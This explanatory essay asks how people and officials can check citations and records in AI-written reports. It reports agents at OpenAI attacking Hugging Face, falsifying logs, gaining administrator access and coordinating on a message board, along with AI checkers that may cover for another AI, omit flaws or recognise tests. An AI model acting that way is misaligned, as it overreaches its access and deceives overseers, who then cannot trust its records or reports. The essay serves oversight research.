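One experiment found far more checking. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each assessed eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. An AI predicted whether each claim was true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of the predictions were wrong. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Participants could open two boxes containing the passages the AI had based its prediction on, and they had five minutes to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research.

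In this experiment, 64 per cent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. This measure is stricter than the ones above, because anyone who left even one of the 16 passages unopened was not counted in the 64 per cent. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues contrast this result with earlier studies in which 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on links, and with a click rate of about 7 per cent for one set of health questions.

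The most obvious difference is that participants could read a short passage beside the claim, without having to load a web page and search it for the relevant part. The researchers also suggest that the AI's explanations, which referred to the passages, may have encouraged people to open them. That can't be the main reason, because 83 per cent of the group without real explanations opened every passage, compared with 55 and 57 per cent of the groups that had them. The explanations seem to have convinced some people that they didn't need to read the evidence.

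The task was different too. People who ask a chatbot a question can stop when they have an answer, but these participants had to decide whether an AI's prediction was good enough to use. In a pilot, the researchers asked whether each claim was true, and participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question partly to draw attention back to the AI, but most participants still read the passages. Because both the task and the position of the evidence differed from those in the link studies, we can't tell how much each contributed to the extra checking. An experiment could separate the two effects by setting everyone the same task and giving half of them links and the other half passages.

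Opening the evidence did not prevent over-reliance. Participants used 73 per cent of the correct predictions and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. Since half of the predictions were wrong, about a third of those they used were wrong. If one prediction in ten had been wrong and participants had behaved the same way, that share would have been about 5 per cent. Participants who chose to do more research may just have been unsure, without having found an error.

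### Passages or explanations?

An experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested which kind of material best helps people catch errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants saw tables of information that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each table had five entries: where the study took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the researchers found and what they recommended.

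The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers asked it for "plausible but incorrect" ones and mixed these in until, on average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. They edited the wrong answers to match the right ones in format and detail. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect, and each of three groups of 54 people had different material to help them:

- the whole article, which they could search;
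- the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, chosen by a standard word-matching formula;
- an explanation written by an AI, without the article.

The table shows the average results. Irons and colleagues plot how many wrong answers people caught but don't print the percentages. The last two columns are therefore calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

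| Material | Seconds per answer | Accuracy (%) | Answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) | Right answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | about 74 | about 91 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 | about 81 | about 84 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 | about 40 | about 98 |

Passages reduced the time per answer by 28 per cent, and the small drop in accuracy could be due to chance. People who read explanations were quicker still, and their accuracy was not significantly lower than that of the other groups, but they accepted nearly every answer. Because 70 per cent of the answers were right, someone who accepted them all would have scored 70 per cent, so overall accuracy does not show how badly this group did on the wrong answers. About one in five of the answers they accepted was wrong, compared with about one in 11 for people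 who read passages, yet they were as confident in their judgements as everyone else.

Suppose officials at the public body investigating an AI developer had to check 400 claims, of which 120 were wrong. At the rates in the table, they would miss about 32 wrong claims if they used whole documents, 23 if they used passages and 71 if they used AI explanations. With passages, they would also reject about 45 of the 280 correct claims, compared with about 26 with whole documents. If they suspect that the AI is misaligned, they may prefer rejecting some correct claims to accepting wrong ones.

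This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer, since the third group had nothing to compare the explanation with. Participants in *Show me the evidence* could also open the passages, and those who saw explanations did not use significantly more wrong predictions than those who didn't. Explanations may be risky mainly when people have nothing else to judge the answer by.

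The explanations were also one-sided. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong. Irons and colleagues had actually told the model that extracted the answers to justify them, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. The result is therefore weak evidence about impartial AI checkers, and better evidence of what happens when an AI defends its own false claims to people who can't see the source, which anchoring is supposed to prevent. Participants in this group also rated their trust in the AI that had supplied the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

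The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as the location of a study. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article did significantly better than people with explanations. They also did somewhat better than people with passages, though that gap could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary depends on. The same may be true of the public body's question about whether a model concealed errors, because answering it is much more like summarizing a study than finding its location.

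Errors were probably easier to catch in this experiment because the articles were short and some of the wrong answers were far from the truth, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. A real citation error may be as small as a single percentage, like the one missing from PwC's press release. A fixed formula chose the passages, so the result may not hold if a hostile AI chooses them. Irons and colleagues also discarded results where people seemed not to have used the material, so the catch rates only cover people who appeared to use it.

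Multiplying the share of claims a reader checks by their catch rate gives an estimate of the share of all errors they find. Someone who checks 10 per cent of the claims at random and catches 80 per cent of the errors among them finds 8 per cent of all the errors. Training them to catch every error in the claims they check would raise the figure only to 10 per cent. If placing the evidence where they will read it led them to check 60 per cent of the claims, the figure would rise to 48 per cent, even without training.

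### Do citations make people trust an answer?

People who don't open a citation can still be influenced by it. Ding and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to see zero, one or five citations and asking them to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw citations to pages that a search engine had matched to the answer, while others saw random links from other participants' questions.

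Answers without citations averaged 7.73, answers with one averaged 8.10 and answers with five averaged 8.17. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so a single citation produced nearly all of the gain.

Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that citations increased trust even when they were random. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, they found that having citations added 0.39 points but having random ones took away 0.27, which leaves random citations only about 0.13 points above none. They did not test this difference across all the answers. When they tested it for answers whose random citations people had checked, the average of 7.55 was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, so all of these results are less certain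 than they appear.

People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as distrust leading people to check, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to refrain from monitoring them. Checking could also reduce trust, but the experiment offers little support for that. Participants who had looked at a random link did not trust the next few answers any less, even though the link's address often had nothing to do with their question.

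In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI more also relied less on the evidence and more on the AI's explanations. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." The correlations are small, but they suggest a problem for anchoring, because the people most likely to accept a false claim are also the least likely to check it. An AI that is accurate for months could also make its users less watchful, and some respondents to the Google survey said this had happened to them.

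Chatbots that cite sources more often may not be more accurate, so the presence of citations may not be a good reason to trust an answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant relationship between citation rate and accuracy across six models, though six is too few to rule one out. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate and ranked third.

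### Confidence labels, source icons and statistics

Developers could also label each answer to show how far to trust it. Warren, Eser and colleagues tested such labels on 5,151 US adults in June 2025. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer had either no label or one of several designs that showed high or low confidence, source icons or both.

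Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start a drug at five times the correct dose.

People who saw confidence labels gave answers labeled high confidence a score of 3.77 and answers labeled low confidence a score of 3.62. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to whether the answers were right, yet the labels changed people's opinion of an answer about as much as its correctness did. Both effects are small, but a misaligned AI could choose its own confidence label.

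Source icons had little effect. People who saw them trusted the answer slightly more than people who saw a confidence percentage, but often not measurably more than people who saw neither. Ding and colleagues found a stronger effect for citations, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable because participants in the icon experiment saw a picture of an answer to somebody else's question and couldn't open the sources.

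After rating the answer, participants learned whether it was right. The different designs then no longer affected trust, and correctness became by far the strongest influence. Wrong answers also reduced trust more when they had been labeled high-confidence than when they had been labeled low-confidence. So people respond strongly to whether an answer is right once they know, but outside an experiment they find out only if someone checks.

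Labels may even discourage checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought it was the probability that an answer was right, and others the share of the answer that came from a source. One assumed that a confident AI had already verified the answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

Statistics can have a similar influence. *Show me the evidence* left out the names of the sources, and some participants tried to judge a passage's reliability from its format, language and figures. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". Nothing in the passages showed that the sources were respectable, so the researchers conclude that the numbers themselves had made the evidence seem credible.

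This raises the worry that an AI could persuade people by filling its arguments with facts, whether or not they are accurate. Few readers would check 20 figures in one answer, and their number might make it look well researched. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't vary how many statistics people saw and the finding comes from written comments. But they warn that evidence picked to support a false story could be highly persuasive, especially if the documents are long.

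### Do paid participants represent the public?

The three experiments that recorded checking in detail all recruited people through Prolific, for sessions of about 17 to 30 minutes. Ding and colleagues note that Prolific participants may be more comfortable with technology than the public. Participants also know that researchers are watching them. *Show me the evidence* excluded 22 people who had failed attention or memory checks, and Irons and colleagues replaced participants who had repeatedly ignored the material, so the results describe people who were paying attention.

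Errors were also unusually common in the experiments. When a third or half of the answers are wrong, participants soon have reason to stay alert. Someone who reads a report with one false claim in 50 may find nothing wrong for an hour and then stop looking. Respondents to the Google survey who gave up checking describe something like this, but none of the experiments lasted long enough to measure it.

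Other differences could make real checkers better than these participants. An official has a stake in a finding that carries their name, while the volunteers had none in whether a study of capercaillie took place in Scotland. Survey respondents said they checked more when the subject was important or when other people would read their work. Irons and colleagues expect that professionals who know how their documents are organised may be less willing to accept an AI's explanation, but they didn't test any professionals. Deadlines could also lead professionals to check less.

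The records of Google searches are more realistic evidence of how the public behaves than the experiments, because nobody had set the searchers a task. The records are a fair guide to how ordinary readers treat a cited summary, but not to what a journalist or opposition politician does with a controversial report.

People may also check less carefully when they like the answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their trust in answers to political questions 0.31 points higher than their trust in other answers. The researchers suggest that participants had asked questions that suited their existing views, though they didn't measure those views. The other experiments used topics such as animal conservation and plant care, on which few participants would have taken sides. Many people who read conclusions about whether an AI company has behaved honestly will already have made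 up their minds.

None of the three Prolific experiments tested an AI that was trying to deceive people on its own initiative. Ding and colleagues used ordinary chatbot answers, and the wrong predictions in *Show me the evidence* came from a fairly small model. CSIRO's false answers were deliberate, but they came from another small model following a one-paragraph instruction. A more capable system could choose which facts to falsify and learn from experience which errors people overlook. The catch rates of 74 and 81 per cent are therefore poor guides to how often people would catch errors from an AI that was trying to avoid detection.

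## Can a conclusion be wrong though every citation checks out?

Suppose officials at the public body check all 400 citations in the AI's report and correctly find that every cited page supports its claim. The report's verdict on the developer could still be wrong if the AI left out contrary evidence, the developer withheld important records, or some of the records are false. Checking the citations more carefully wouldn't reveal any of these problems.

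### Eight passes out of 20

Suppose the developer's model has taken 20 independent tests of honesty, passing ten and failing ten. An honest model passes each test with a probability of two thirds and a dishonest one with a probability of one third, so each pass doubles the odds that the model is honest and each failure halves them. Someone who started at even odds and saw all the results would still be at even odds.

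But the AI's report cites only eight of the passes. Officials can confirm all eight in the test logs. If they double the odds for each pass, they reach 256 to 1 and conclude that the model is almost certainly honest.

The officials' arithmetic would be right if somebody had chosen the eight tests without knowing the results. But if the AI searched for eight passes to cite, officials have learned only that the model passed at least eight of its 20 tests. An honest model will do that 99.6 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 34 per cent of the time. Officials who know how the AI chose its evidence should therefore raise their odds that the model is honest only to about 3 to 1. If there had been 100 tests, even a dishonest model would almost certainly have passed eight, and the citations would be worthless as evidence.

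Citations can also share an origin. If the eight citations were to different articles about the same test, together they would justify odds of at most 2 to 1.

An AI can select evidence in this way without intending to deceive. Rasheed and colleagues argue that research agents aim to complete a task, such as producing a finished paper, more than to protect the truth. They also note that the agents' search tools retrieve text on the same topic as a claim, whether or not it supports the claim. A search for evidence that a treatment relieves a symptom can therefore return both studies that found an effect and studies that found none. An agent that stops reading once it has enough support for its sentence may leave out the studies that found no effect.

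### Can sceptical readers force full disclosure?

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately modelled sellers who know the quality of their product. The seller can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever the seller discloses, but the seller can stay silent. Both showed that sceptical buyers can force the seller to reveal everything.

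Suppose quality is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely.

1. If buyers assume that a silent seller is average, they expect a score of 50. Any seller with a higher score gains by disclosing it.
2. Buyers realise that the sellers who remain silent score below 50, so they now expect 25. Sellers with scores between 25 and 50 then gain by disclosing theirs.
3. The same reasoning repeats until only a seller with a score of 0 has no reason to speak.

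Officials who know there were 20 honesty tests can use this argument against the AI by treating every unreported result as a failure. A report of eight passes then implies 12 failures, and the odds fall to 1 to 16. The AI gets a more favourable verdict by citing all ten passes, which brings the odds to even. The full record supports the same odds, and officials reach them without trusting the AI or seeing any failed tests.

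The argument works only if buyers know what evidence the seller has. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers can hide bad news if some of them have no news, because a silent seller might then have nothing to report. In the example with scores, suppose half of the sellers have never had their product tested and buyers can't tell which. Sellers with scores below about 41 can then stay silent, and buyers will expect a silent seller to score about 41. If 90 per cent of sellers have a score, the cut-off drops to about 24, but sellers below it can still hide their scores.

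Open-ended research is further from the ideal, because nobody knows how many relevant documents exist, how many of them the AI found or what should count as one piece of evidence. The public body's report leaves 9,600 pages uncited, and most of them probably have nothing to do with concealment. If officials assumed that every uncited page was damaging, they would condemn any developer with a large archive, but if they assumed that none was, the AI would have no reason to mention the damaging ones.

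### One-sided answers

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured how often AI answers leave out one side of an argument. They used debate questions whose wording leaned towards one side, and an AI judge labelled each statement in the answer as for, against or neutral towards that side. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

Deep research agents often failed this test. GPT-5's answers were one-sided 54.7 per cent of the time, YouChat's 63.1 per cent and Copilot's 94.8 per cent. Deep research modes were less likely than ordinary AI search to be both one-sided and highly confident, but readers can't tell from a more modest tone what the agent left out.

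These figures show that an agent can search many sources by itself and still present only one side of a contested question. They don't show how often the conclusions were wrong. An answer that correctly rejects a baseless claim may count as one-sided because there is little to say in the claim's favour. The test can also miss imbalance, since an answer with 30 statements for a proposal and one against it would pass.

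The person asking may be partly responsible for a wrong conclusion. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models tended to agree with the view a user had implied. If one official asks an AI for evidence that the developer hid errors, and another asks for evidence that the developer was open about them, they may get different selections of evidence, and every citation in both reports could be accurate.

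### Three remedies for selection

Officials could set a search plan before the AI starts, listing the records it must search, the terms it must use and the results it must report. If the plan names all 20 tests, a report with eight results is visibly missing 12, and officials can again treat unreported results as bad news. Goldhaber and Sourbut similarly want people to gather evidence without bias, or describe the search well enough that readers can allow for the bias. In a fixed collection of records, officials can also run a simple word search themselves and compare the number of matching pages with the number the AI reported.

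A search plan covers only what its writer thought of. A search for "conceal" would miss an email that says "let's keep this out of the release notes". If the AI writes the plan after seeing the records, it can choose terms that avoid the damaging records.

Another rule would require the AI to list the evidence against its conclusion. This helps with careless omissions, because an AI that must look for opposing evidence is more likely to find some. It does less against deliberate deception, because the AI can list too few objections or choose the weakest ones. The table shows what a reader would conclude about the model that passed ten tests and failed ten if they took the citations at face value.

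| Evidence in front of the reader | Odds that the model is honest |
|---|---|
| 8 passes | 256 to 1 |
| 8 passes and 2 failures | 64 to 1 |
| 8 passes, and 8 failures from a second analyst | 1 to 1 |
| All 10 passes and 10 failures | 1 to 1 |

The report with two failures looks balanced and would pass Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' test, but it badly misleads the reader. If the AI instead reports that it found no contrary evidence, it makes a universal claim that officials can't confirm from the pages it cites.

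A second analyst with the opposite brief does better in this example. One analyst looks for evidence that the model is honest, and the other looks for evidence that it isn't. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between people with opposing interests can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the right decision. Neither side has to be fair if each can find and present what the other leaves out.

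The opponent needs access to all the records and has to search them independently. Rasheed and colleagues observe that AI reviewers often work from the same evidence as the AI that wrote the report. Those reviewers can check whether the report is consistent with that evidence, but not whether the writer looked in the wrong place. Two analysts built on the same AI model may also share a blind spot or a reason to hide something.

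Equal space for both sides can create a different error. If the model had passed 15 tests and failed five, the full record would justify odds of 1,024 to 1. But if each analyst could cite only five results, the reader would see five passes and five failures and conclude that the evidence was evenly split. A fixed plan that gives the total number of tests would correct this mistake, so the remedies work better together.

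### What outsiders could see at OpenAI

Even a well-planned search can't find records that the searcher isn't allowed to see. Much of the evidence about an AI system's conduct is on its developer's computers, including records of what the system did during training and testing and what the developer's staff knew about it. CSET describes the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

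Developers sometimes give outside investigators access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then gave access to METR, a research organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the inquiry's limits in unusual detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

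OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for. The questions didn't cover earlier unauthorised behaviour during training, later damage to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. They also couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

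On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the attack, so they are a poor guide to what the other agents did. After METR raised the gaps in its data, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which it chose with a simple text search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was coordinated. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts.

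METR also tested whether the collection was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to a transcript. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The method is a good defence against selection, because a random sample from one record can expose gaps in another. It can't detect anything missing from both records, and OpenAI had supplied both. But METR did find signs that the agents had also communicated elsewhere, though probably not much.

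The investigators could read only a small part of this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would have totaled about a billion words, which would take one person more than 20 years to read at eight hours a day. The investigators therefore had AI agents search the transcripts and pick out a small number of passages for people to inspect.

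Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, so part of the inquiry relied on the judgement of a model whose conduct was under investigation. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked as far as they could. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. METR noticed no lies but said it wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

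Readers of the published report see less than the investigators did. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings.

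A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with as much access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself thinks a full inquiry, including into how training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months and would need deep access.

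The limited inquiry was still much better than a statement from the company. The investigators found gaps, asked for more records and received them, and told readers which questions they left open. Others can cite their report for what the transcripts showed about a particular week, but not for whether OpenAI's models had behaved this way all along.

### When the evidence stays confidential

Readers could check even less of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers make faster progress. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material,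 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers can't infer much from a redaction, because a developer with commercial secrets has reason to hide favourable evidence too. In the models of Grossman and Milgrom, buyers could treat a seller's silence as bad news because they would know that the evidence existed, but those models assume that disclosure costs the seller nothing. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR has less reason than Anthropic to reassure them, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

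When a company publishes its argument, outsiders can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based a conclusion about automated AI research partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the evidence didn't adequately support that conclusion. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. A reader could have confirmed that Anthropic quoted the survey correctly and still missed these problems.

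### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces a prototype R&D Automation Index, which is harder for outsiders to examine. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

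By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic examined internal records, such as Slack messages, and had its own models assign the ratings, so Claude was helping to assess its own contribution. People outside the company couldn't read the records to check the ratings.

If the models had wrongly classed one in ten of the other tasks as led by AI, the index would have been about 10 per cent in February even if Claude had led nothing. So a constant error of that size can't explain the rise, though an error that grew over the six months could. For example, Claude might have written more of the August records and described its own contribution generously. People could test this by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the models' ratings.

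Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's view that other developers could reproduce the measurement with their own data and have third parties validate it. If OpenAI used the method on its own records, people could compare the two companies, but to confirm Anthropic's 26 per cent, somebody would have to repeat the analysis on Anthropic's records. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor numbers like this one.

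Anthropic also chose which numbers to publish. According to Mint, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work during a sample week in July. Readers can't tell whether that week was typical without the figures for other weeks.

Both the index and METR's investigation used a company's AI to read records that the company controlled. At OpenAI, outsiders could at least inspect the raw transcripts, question the selection and report the model's mistakes. Anthropic published the index without a comparable outside check, so for outsiders the 26 per cent is the company's own estimate.

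### False records

A complete set of records can still mislead people if some are false. Rasheed and colleagues warn that AI-written junk science has entered Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. Later authors or AI systems can summarise and cite these invented results, and readers may eventually take them for established findings.

People can also plant the same false claim on many websites for AI systems to find and cite. A reader then has to trace where each page got the claim, and count the pages as one source if they all got it from the same place.

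The AI that writes the public body's report can't add pages to the records. But the developer supplied those records, and someone there could have forged a memo or changed a date first. The developer's AI systems may also have written some of the logs.

METR found that agents had falsified logs at OpenAI in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the logs showed a different action from the one the agents had taken. All the cases were small experiments and obvious. METR looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but it acknowledged that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

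METR had a similar doubt about the message board. OpenAI had said that by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to a system running the software that stored the board's contents, and OpenAI didn't copy those contents until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. A log is normally a primary source for what an AI did, but if the AI can edit the log, people need some other reason to believe it.

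### What signatures and timestamps prove

Cryptographic methods can make some kinds of forgery much harder. Most of them start with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, and with a modern method nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Anyone who has a file's old hash can therefore calculate a new one and compare the two to see whether the file has changed.

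A signer creates a digital signature from a file's hash using a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the signature is valid, somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file. An official could use this to confirm that a memo was signed with an engineer's key and hadn't been edited since.

The signature doesn't show that the memo is true. It doesn't prove that the engineer wrote it either, because someone else may have stolen the key or had permission to use it. An AI agent with access to its developer's keys could sign a false log. When a developer signs its own records, the signature shows only that the developer stands by them, which is weak evidence that the developer is honest. A signed document that damages the signer is more convincing, since few people forge evidence against themselves.

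A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. The owner sends the file's hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without needing to see the file. If the developer had timestamped a test log in March, nobody could rewrite it in September and pass it off as the March version. But somebody could have falsified the log before it was timestamped. The timestamp also doesn't show when the file was written, because an old file could receive its first timestamp today.

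An independent timestamp on a 13 July copy of the message board at OpenAI would have let METR detect any later change to those messages, but not changes made before the copy.

Timestamps can also expose some omissions. Suppose the developer numbers its test results as they arrive, includes the hash of each entry in the next to form a chain, and regularly publishes the latest hash. If it later removes an unfavourable result, the remaining entries will no longer produce the published hash. Officials would know how many results the developer had recorded, so a sceptical reader could treat a missing one as bad news. The developer could still run a test without recording it, or keep a second chain that it never mentions.

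Content credentials are signed labels for photographs, videos and other media. Under the main standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a camera or editing program attaches a label that can state which device or software made the file and how people have edited it. The signature makes it possible to detect later changes to the file or the label. The label is only as reliable as whoever signed it, and a genuine photograph can still show a fake document on a screen.

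People can also strip the label from a file, often just by taking a screenshot, so a missing label is not evidence of forgery. Goldhaber and Sourbut include signed hardware and watermarks among the possible guarantees of where information came from, but they don't want every device or message to identify its owner, because people can have good reasons to remove such data. They say in a footnote to their essay that people wrote all of it except the images, and add, "Citation: trust us." A signature could prove that they published that claim, but not that it was true.

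## Can AI help with the checking without restoring the circle?

At 12 minutes per claim, officials at the public body would need 80 hours to check a report with 400 claims. They could save time by giving the job to a second AI, but whether that brings back the circularity depends on what the second AI supplies and how people use it.

| Help with checking | Example | What people rely on |
|---|---|---|
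| Fixed rule | A program tests whether a quotation appears in the cited document | A program that anyone can read and run |
| Pointer | An AI shows the passage that supports or contradicts a claim | Their own reading of the passage |
| Verdict | An AI reports that the source supports the claim | The AI's judgement |

### What a fixed rule can settle

An ordinary program can test whether a link opens, whether a quoted sentence appears on the cited page, whether a script prints the reported figure, and whether a file still matches its published hash. It gives the same result whoever runs it. An AI can write the program, as long as somebody reads the code or tests it on cases with known answers.

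In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a rule of this kind with an AI judge. They had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and attach a short quotation from the guidelines to every claim. A program then searched the cited section for each quotation, ignoring small differences in formatting and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. It rejected 31 per cent of the citations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and none of those from Claude Opus 5.

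Next, the AI judge read each claim beside its quotations and decided how much of the claim they supported. Although 98.0 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims had a matching quotation, the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3 and 75.6 per cent. Most of the other quotations supported only part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, they often found the missing evidence, and the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1 per cent.

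A quotation rule would let the public body remove invented quotations in seconds, and officials could read a sentence or two instead of a page. They would still need a link to the surrounding text, because a rule that allows ellipses would also accept a quotation that leaves out the word "not". The program that applies the rule should report "could not check" separately from "passed", so that officials don't mistake a missing document for a confirmed one.

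Somebody has to decide which questions a rule can settle, and AI models are unreliable at this. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) compared how four models sorted 231 requirements from regulatory texts into those a machine could check and those that need judgement. The models' agreement was between 0.20 and 0.50 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was at least 0.92 on much clearer cases.

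The models were especially likely to overestimate what a machine could check when a requirement for AI agents mentioned a data field, such as one recording a customer's consent. A program can confirm that the field contains "yes", but not that the customer understood the question. When all four models classified one of these requirements for agents as machine-checkable, they were right only 83 per cent of the time.

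### Pointing to evidence and flaws

One of the tools Forethought proposes is a "does the paper actually say that?" button, which would show a claim next to the relevant quotation. The AI finds the passage, and the reader compares it with the claim. If the AI picks an irrelevant passage, the reader can see that it doesn't support the claim. If the AI invents a passage, applying the quotation rule will expose it. The passage is still an anchor because its value as evidence doesn't depend on why the AI chose it.

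In his argument with Wentworth about delegation, Christiano discusses a similar use of AI, which is to point out flaws. He accepts that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security problem, but says that once somebody has found and explained a real one, other people can usually confirm it quite easily. So an AI that nobody trusts can still help oversee another AI, for example by finding a memo that disproves the report's claim that no engineer raised concerns.

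Christiano challenged his critics to produce a program with a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out. Wentworth replied that such cases would be hard to recognise, so the fact that people haven't noticed any is weak evidence that they are rare. He also cited juries, which he considers very unreliable even though each side's lawyer can explain what is wrong with the other's case. Another reader objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons.

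Which of them is right probably depends on the flaw. Almost anyone can confirm that a memo contradicts a sentence, but an official without statistical training may be unable to tell whether an objection to the report's method is sound. A hostile checker could also raise more plausible objections than the officials have time to review. Dismissing 1,000 of them at five minutes each would take more than 80 hours, and the checker would have saved no time.

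### Why silence from the checker proves little

The argument works only when the checker finds something. One of Wentworth's readers points out that if someone keeps fixing the problems an AI reports and asking for more, the AI will eventually report that there are none left. People would then need a reason to believe that answer.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the report contains a serious error. An honest checker would find the error 90 per cent of the time and would never raise a false alarm, so if it found nothing, the chance of an error would fall to about 9 per cent. A checker that was covering for the first AI would report nothing either way, so the chance would stay at 50 per cent. Officials who thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a cover-up should therefore put the chance of an error at about 22 per cent if the checker reported nothing. How much they can conclude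 from such a result depends on how far they trust the checker, whereas a genuine memo is equally good evidence whoever found it.

An AI can also leave problems unmentioned without trying to deceive anyone. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not mentioned but identified immediately when asked. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that training by reward discourages models from pointing out issues in their own work, because they would lose reward for doing so.

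It may help to check the report with a different model from the one that wrote it, and to ask that model narrow questions, such as whether page 212 gives the percentage. Officials can also plant errors in a copy of the report and count how many the checker finds. This measures how well the checker finds errors like the planted ones, but a misaligned AI might recognise the test.

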